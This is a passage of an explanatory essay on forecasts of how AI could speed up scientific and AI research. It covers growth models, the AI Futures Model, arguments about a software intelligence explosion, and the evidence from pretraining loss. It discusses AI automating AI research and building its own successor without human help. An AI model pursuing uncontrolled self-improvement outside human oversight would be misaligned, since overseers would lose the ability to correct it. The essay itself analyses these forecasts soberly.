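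Radar Digital reports that about 40% of the 528 scientists surveyed in the study expected AI to carry out whole research projects on its own by 2030, and about 64% expected this by 2035, while 16% thought it would never happen. Most respondents worked in the life and health sciences and already used AI, so they may be more optimistic than other scientists. The study itself gives no date for full automation.

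### Amodei and Acemoglu

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Those 5 to 10 years would begin once AI systems were better than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and millions of copies could work at once, a situation he called "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

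Amodei lists obstacles that intelligence may not remove: experiments that take a fixed time, missing data, systems too complex to predict, laws and human habits, and the limits of physics. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because many experiments have to be done in sequence. Agrawal and colleagues place his view at the optimistic end of the debate but note that he emphasises bottlenecks.

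His case for a tenfold gain rests mainly on better choices about what to try. A small number of scientists make many of the major discoveries in biology, often several each, which suggests to him that skill matters more than running many experiments. He adds that people could have made some discoveries much earlier. Scientists knew about the bacterial DNA sequences behind CRISPR in the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn the system into a gene-editing tool.

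The CRISPR example is fair evidence that better choices could save decades, but the better choice is much easier to see in hindsight. In 1990, a scientist would have had to know to pursue the CRISPR sequences out of a great many unexplained observations in biology, most of which never led to anything comparable.

The prediction is also well above the company's later scenarios. In those, if AI did all the non-physical work in biology, output would rise three- to fourfold, not tenfold. For a tenfold rise with AI at the assumed price, each discovery would have to take about one-sixth as much physical work, by either of the two formulas above. Robots could provide some of that reduction, and better-chosen experiments could provide more. The scenarios leave out both, so they don't refute Amodei's prediction, but they show how much it depends on robots and better-chosen experiments.

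It also depends on AI reaching the level he describes. TsviBT (2026), in *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?*, considers what would happen if AI kept roughly its present mix of abilities. Some tasks might run 10 or 100 times faster, while others, such as designing new kinds of experiment or understanding concepts, might speed up only a bit. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that even in Amodei's world, people will still face barriers to putting ideas to use.

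The economist Daron Acemoglu reached a much more modest conclusion in 2024, also by adding up tasks. He estimated that over ten years, businesses would profitably use AI for tasks worth about 4.6% of the economy and cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a total productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade, which he treated as an upper limit. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains that the estimate is low because companies can profitably automate only a limited share of tasks, and because most of the evidence on savings comes from tasks that are easy for AI.

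Acemoglu's figure and Amodei's answer different questions, though people sometimes compare them as if they answered the same one. Acemoglu's calculation leaves out any effect AI has by changing science, because he thought large advances of that kind unlikely within ten years. Agrawal and colleagues disagreed in 2025, arguing that AI was already changing how scientists search. The proofs of 2026 have settled this disagreement in Agrawal's favor for mathematics, only two years into Acemoglu's decade. They don't show that his estimate for the wider economy is wrong, since few companies become more productive from knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

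Forecasts for the whole economy still differ widely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses one model with different assumptions about how much work AI will do. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and the economy grows by 15% a year.

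### Allowing for a mistaken direction

Anthropic's scenarios leave out the possibility that a field is on the wrong line of research. A project that tests the wrong protein counts as output, just as a project that tests the right protein does. Radar Digital lists the quality of hypotheses among the things the simulations don't fully capture.

The weights in these forecasts may not reflect how much each activity matters. Scientists in the survey ranked generating ideas and hypotheses as the most important activity for their results but spend only 7.1% of their time on it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). By the simple cost formula, AI that took over only this activity would raise output by about 7%. Yet if it chose better lines of research than people do, it could double a laboratory's chance of ever finding a drug. The scenarios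 could therefore be too low as well as too high. AI already has some influence on these choices, since Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring research directions often ask it what to investigate.

Amodei's prediction allows for mistakes indirectly, because the 50 to 100 years of progress he wants to compress would include many wrong turns, and he expects better judgement to avoid some of them. But he gives no separate probability that a whole line of research is mistaken. This omission may not matter much for biology in general, because many lines run in parallel and some will succeed, but it matters a great deal for a cure for one particular disease.

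Davidson's method deals with the problem most directly. The basic formula allows for a very low chance of success per trial, but it still implies that success will come eventually, given enough trials. Davidson therefore also considers assigning some probability to AGI being impossible. A forecaster can do the same for any line of research that may not contain the discovery.

The two methods can be combined, with the task scenarios supplying the number of trials. Take the goal that has resisted 70 years of work, again with a first-trial chance of 1/300 if the line is right. Suppose that the extra output begins at once and consists of additional trials of the same quality:

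| Research output | Chance in 20 years if the line is certainly right | If there was a 20% chance at the start that it is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5% | 4% |
| 2 times | 10% | 7% |
| 3.5 times | 16% | 12% |
| 16 times | 46% | 35% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 76% |

The last figure is 76% rather than 80% because the 70 failures have already raised the chance that the line is mistaken from 20% to 24%. A forecaster who initially gave the line only an even chance of being right would now put that chance at 45%. With 16 times the output, that forecaster would give a 21% chance of success within 20 years.

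## What do the models say about AI that speeds up AI research?

Unlike a better drug, a better AI system can help build the next one. AI research can therefore form a feedback loop, in which better AI does more research and that research produces better AI. The rising difficulty of research works against this loop. Bloom and colleagues measured that rise for chips and crops, where each further improvement takes more research than the last.

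Most models of this feedback start from the growth equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. For AI, the level of technology is *software efficiency*, S, which measures how much a company can get out of a given amount of computing power. In suitable units,

**growth rate of software efficiency = research effort / S^β**

Suppose that computing power stays fixed and that better software raises research effort in proportion to S^m. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(m − β), and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − m) times as long as the one before. If m is larger than β, the doublings come faster and faster. If β is larger, they slow down, although the software keeps improving. Small differences matter a great deal. If the first doubling takes six months, a thousandfold improvement (ten doublings) takes this long:

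| Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 20% less time than the last | 27 months |
| The same time as the last | 5 years |
| 20% more time than the last | 13 years |

### Experiments and taste

The most detailed public model of this process is the AI Futures Model, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in December 2025. It treats AI research as a search in which a company runs experiments and keeps what works:

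**research effort = experiment throughput × research taste**

Throughput depends on the company's coders and computing power. Taste is the value the company gets from each experiment, which depends on how well it sets directions, chooses experiments and learns from the results.

Suppose that coding labor rises a hundredfold and computing power stays the same. The model assumes that coders working in parallel lose much of their effect, so it raises their labor to the power 0.5, and the hundredfold rise counts as tenfold. The result goes into a weighted version of the formula that Benjamin Jones uses for weak links:

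**throughput = (a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

L is coding labor after that adjustment, and C is computing power for experiments raised to the power 0.65, both relative to their present levels. The default value of ρ is about −0.155, which makes labor and computing power slight complements, so that more of one helps less when the other is scarce. The weight a sets the limit on what labor can do alone, since with unlimited coders throughput would rise to a^(1/ρ). The modelers are very unsure of this limit and give a 90% interval from 2 to 201. The middle row below uses the interval's midpoint on a logarithmic scale:

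| Limit with unlimited coders | Weight a | Throughput with 100 times the coding labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.2 times |
| 20 | 0.63 | 2.1 times |
| 201 | 0.44 | 3.3 times |

In the middle case, a hundredfold rise in coding labor would only double throughput, while a tenfold rise in computing power would raise it about 2.5 times. The hundredfold rise is also hard to achieve, because in the model the slowest coding tasks limit total output. If AI did half of the tasks at no cost and people moved to the other half, coding labor would rise only 2.8-fold. AI would have to do about 95% of the tasks to raise it a hundredfold.

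Taste has no such limit, because it multiplies everything else. In the model, the median researcher at a leading company has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7. The average is about 1.1, so a company whose AI systems all matched that top researcher would get about 3.4 times as much from the same experiments. That is slightly more than it would gain from multiplying its coding labor by a hundred in the most favorable row of the table.

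The model then extends the scale beyond people, so that a system nine standard deviations above the median researcher would choose experiments about 50 times as valuable, before allowing for an eventual ceiling. No researcher has ever been that far above the median, and the direct evidence for the scale's shape within the human range is a survey with 12 responses.

An earlier model, outlined in *Pseudocode for the model*, defines taste more concretely. It has a pool of 10,000 possible experiments, each with its own running time and effect on efficiency. A team with a taste of 4 draws four experiments at random and runs the one with the largest expected gain for the team's time. The team therefore runs an experiment from the best 1% of the pool about 4% of the time, compared with 1% for a team with a taste of 1.

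With the settings that Eli Lifland, one of the modelers, chose in December 2025, improvements in research taste alone made each doubling of research speed take less time than the last in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the last. Growth in computing power made up for much of this slowdown, so the median simulation still took about five years to get from AI that could replace all of a company's coders to superintelligence.

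The predicted date when AI could replace the coders was less stable. The first version based it on the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and one uncertain assumption about that trend could move the date from 2028 to 2049. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives most weight to a different measure, the factor by which AI speeds up coding at leading companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the modelers, put this factor at 2 and assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. He expected AI to be able to replace the coders when the factor reaches 20, which would take about 21 months because the excess has to grow from 1 to 19.

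The starting factor is uncertain too. A METR study found a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated about 4 in an April 2026 survey. The same calculation gives 33 months with a starting factor of 1.2 and 13 months with a factor of 4. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. According to METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, on standard economic assumptions, this implies a factor above 2 for individual researchers.

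The update also slowed the feedback by adding a delay that the first version had left out. A new training method helps with research only after the company has trained a model with it.

### Two simpler models

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether software could improve faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips once AI does all the research. Their test is whether doubling research effort more than doubles software efficiency. If it does, an AI company can run more than twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, which makes the next round of improvement faster.

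Eth and Davidson estimate this ratio by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. For example, the computing power needed to run an image-recognition program of a given quality fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. If the number of researchers had doubled every 20 months, each doubling of researchers would have brought 20/15, or 1.33, doublings of efficiency. After looking at several fields, they conclude that the ratio is probably above one, so the feedback would overcome diminishing returns.

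The comparison probably overstates the researchers' contribution, because the computing power available for their experiments also grew greatly each year. With a fixed stock of chips, it would stop growing. Eth and Davidson name this and the months it takes to train each new system as the two main obstacles. They answer that more efficient software also reduces the computing power needed for experiments and training runs. That is true if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Trammell's limit on how many researchers can usefully work in parallel would be another obstacle.

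METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* reduces the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model to eight. Kwa, who wrote it, assumes that AI does a share f of the tasks and that people spread themselves over the rest:

**research output = (human labor / (1 − f))^α × (computing power)^ζ**

When f reaches 99%, people can put a hundred times as much labor into each remaining task. Under Kwa's assumptions, α is between about 0.1 and 0.35, so the extra labor multiplies research output by only 1.6 to 5 if computing power stays fixed. The AI Futures Model gives a similar gain for a hundredfold rise in coding labor.

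METR's model nevertheless predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research during 2032, and that research output will be 300 to 3,000 times its early-2026 level by 2035. It reaches these figures without superhuman taste or automation of the last few tasks, largely because computing power keeps growing, by 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. The prediction depends most on β and on how quickly better software turns into more automation. The second is close to a guess, as Kwa assumes that efficiency has to improve anywhere from 4.5-fold to 67-fold for AI to go from doing 50% of the tasks to 73%.

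### Three imaginary companies

Because nobody has observed a company with fully automated research, Ryan Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) try to estimate its speed indirectly. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, they compare three companies that use the same total amount of computing, measured in years of work by Nvidia's H100 chip:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
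|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All like today's median | Like today's staff | All like the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers work 50 times faster than people, so they experience 50 years of work in one calendar year. Most people would expect SlowCorp to get very little done in its week. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's work in at most a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. They argue that if losing that much labor makes progress at least ten times slower than NormalCorp's, a comparable gain should speed it up by a similar factor. Their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make progress about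 20 times faster than NormalCorp.

SlowCorp gets at most a tenth as much progress out of the same computing power, and AutomatedCorp should get at least ten times as much.

However, losing time may slow research more than gaining time by the same factor speeds it up. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water harvests far less wheat, but one with a hundred times the usual water harvests hardly any more. The throughput formula of the AI Futures Model has a milder asymmetry. With the middle value of a, staff who work 50 times slower cut throughput 5.7-fold, while staff who work 50 times faster raise it only 3.3-fold. Including the increase in AutomatedCorp's staff, raised to the power 0.5, brings the gain to about five, and its researchers' better taste brings it to about 17. This is close to 20, but more than a third of the multiplication comes from taste rather than from time or staff numbers.

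Greenblatt and Lifland reply that we have no reason to think today's companies are exactly at the point where extra labor stops helping. Aliens who thought 50 times slower than people could also argue that extra labor wouldn't help them, and they would be wrong if people do much better than the aliens. The computing power used in AI research has also grown more than ten-millionfold since 2012, so the balance between labor and computing has already shifted greatly without research stalling.

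A commenter answered that the shift was gradual, which gave researchers time to adapt. SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher but would not know how to use them, and it could not finish an ordinary training run in a week. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have automated far more of its experiments and do much better. This objection weakens the estimate of at least tenfold, but it doesn't show that AutomatedCorp would gain little.

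Another commenter doubted that the extra researchers would make different discoveries, since a thousand groups working in parallel might reach the same 20 insights 50 times each. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that the AI researchers vary enough to avoid this. The experiments with copies of Claude described earlier suggest that a company would have to create that variety deliberately, for example by giving each copy a different starting direction.

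### If the next advance lies elsewhere

In all of these models, improvements get harder to find but don't run out until software nears its ultimate limits. Today's leading systems all come from one broad line of research, which trains large neural networks on text and then uses *reinforcement learning* to reward them for successful answers. That line of research might stop yielding improvements much earlier. In the model with a pool of 10,000 experiments, a team with perfect taste runs the best experiment in the pool but can't find ideas outside it.

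Suppose that the present approach can double in efficiency ten more times, and that further progress needs an approach no one is pursuing. At the fivefold yearly improvement that METR's model assumes for early 2026, the ten doublings take 4.3 years. Suppose also that companies start looking for a new approach only after that, and would need ten years to find one at today's pace. The whole process takes 14.3 years. If AI makes both parts ten times faster, it takes 1.4 years. If AI speeds up only work on the present approach, it takes 10.4 years, ten of which are spent finding the new one.

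Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level AI, and he favors systems that learn how the physical world behaves. If he is right, faster work on language models mostly exhausts the wrong approach sooner. François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests of abstract reasoning, went further in 2024, saying that OpenAI had set back progress towards general AI by perhaps five to ten years, because leading laboratories stopped publishing and language models drew attention away from everything else.

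Chollet's case soon weakened. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% on the first ARC test, which nearly all earlier language models had failed. OpenAI built o3 by adding a lot of reinforcement learning to a language model, so the crowded line of research on language models had itself produced a new direction.

In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes that AI researchers occasionally have a radical idea like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but mostly they scale up a system, see what breaks and fix it. He expects AI that can do only the latter to keep improving itself, though more slowly than AI with original ideas. He gives a better than 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

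Clark's evidence is strongest for work within a known approach. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to make a small training program run faster. The average speedup rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026, while a person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Clark wrote before the mathematical results of October and November 2026. Given those results, his view that AI can't yet produce radical ideas now seems too cautious, at least for mathematics.

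*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) offers some support for Clark's picture of the field. Patel and Han trained small models with each year's public methods and each year's public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. This means much of the progress came from collecting and filtering text. But the comparison starts two years after the transformer appeared, so it shows how progress happens between changes of approach and doesn't measure how often the field needs a new approach.

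If the two gains multiply, the combined gain is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is far below the fivefold a year in METR's model. However, leading companies may have better methods than the public ones, and Patel and Han left out reinforcement learning.

Kokotajlo is more optimistic about direction. He finds it plausible that current systems lack something important, such as the ability to keep learning after training, but expects new paradigms to follow soon after AI greatly speeds up research. Kwa's view falls between the two. He thinks a lack of architectural breakthroughs is one thing that could stall progress, but that one or two new ways to use computing power might be enough to keep it going.

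Faster research should let a company try more unusual ideas with the same staff. But those ideas are hard to judge, because many that work in small models fail in large ones, and some work only in large ones. A commenter on the three-company argument asked whether anyone could have developed reasoning models through experiments on systems the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. If not, small experiments are like a laboratory test with low predictive validity, and could lead a company to quickly reject the right approach.

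The taste parameter is a single number that covers both choosing the next experiment and choosing the line of research, so it doesn't settle this. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans' research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. Such tasks can test whether a system predicts which experiments will work, but they provide much less evidence about whether it would notice a promising approach that nobody has tried.

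### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

Companies seldom publish data that could test these models, but in November 2026 OpenAI released an unusually long record of its language models' *pretraining loss* in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning. It is the logarithm of *perplexity*. A language model with a perplexity of 3 is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among three equally likely options.

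Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%.

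This doesn't mean that OpenAI searches seven times faster, because loss also falls when a company trains a larger model on more data, even without new ideas. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power that was already available. By Cotra and colleagues' figures, loss has fallen by an average of roughly 0.045 a year since 2022, about twice the old rate. If gw is right, that average may be closer to the true pace throughout the period, and the sudden change reflects a backlog.

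The backlog explanation fits the timing, since the break came at about the same time as the model that OpenAI's president described as two years of research coming together. It would be less convincing if loss kept falling at the new rate through 2027, after the backlog had run out. A more direct test would be to train models using each year's methods and the same amount of computing power, as Patel and Han did on a small scale. The difference in loss would show how much the research had contributed, but not how much of that research AI had done. The public optimization records had shown no clear change of pace by August.

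Loss also doesn't reflect changes of direction. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a similar curve for Anthropic and pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Loss alone would therefore not have shown one of the most important advances of 2024.

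Broader measures do show that advance. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist adds that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, by a factor of about two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. OpenAI's acceleration came before coding agents were much use, so Anthropic's may be the same gain from reinforcement learning a year later, rather than the result of coding agents, as many people believe. But Anthropic's researchers began to rely on coding agents at about the same time as its acceleration, so the dates alone don't show whether the company searched faster or in a better direction.
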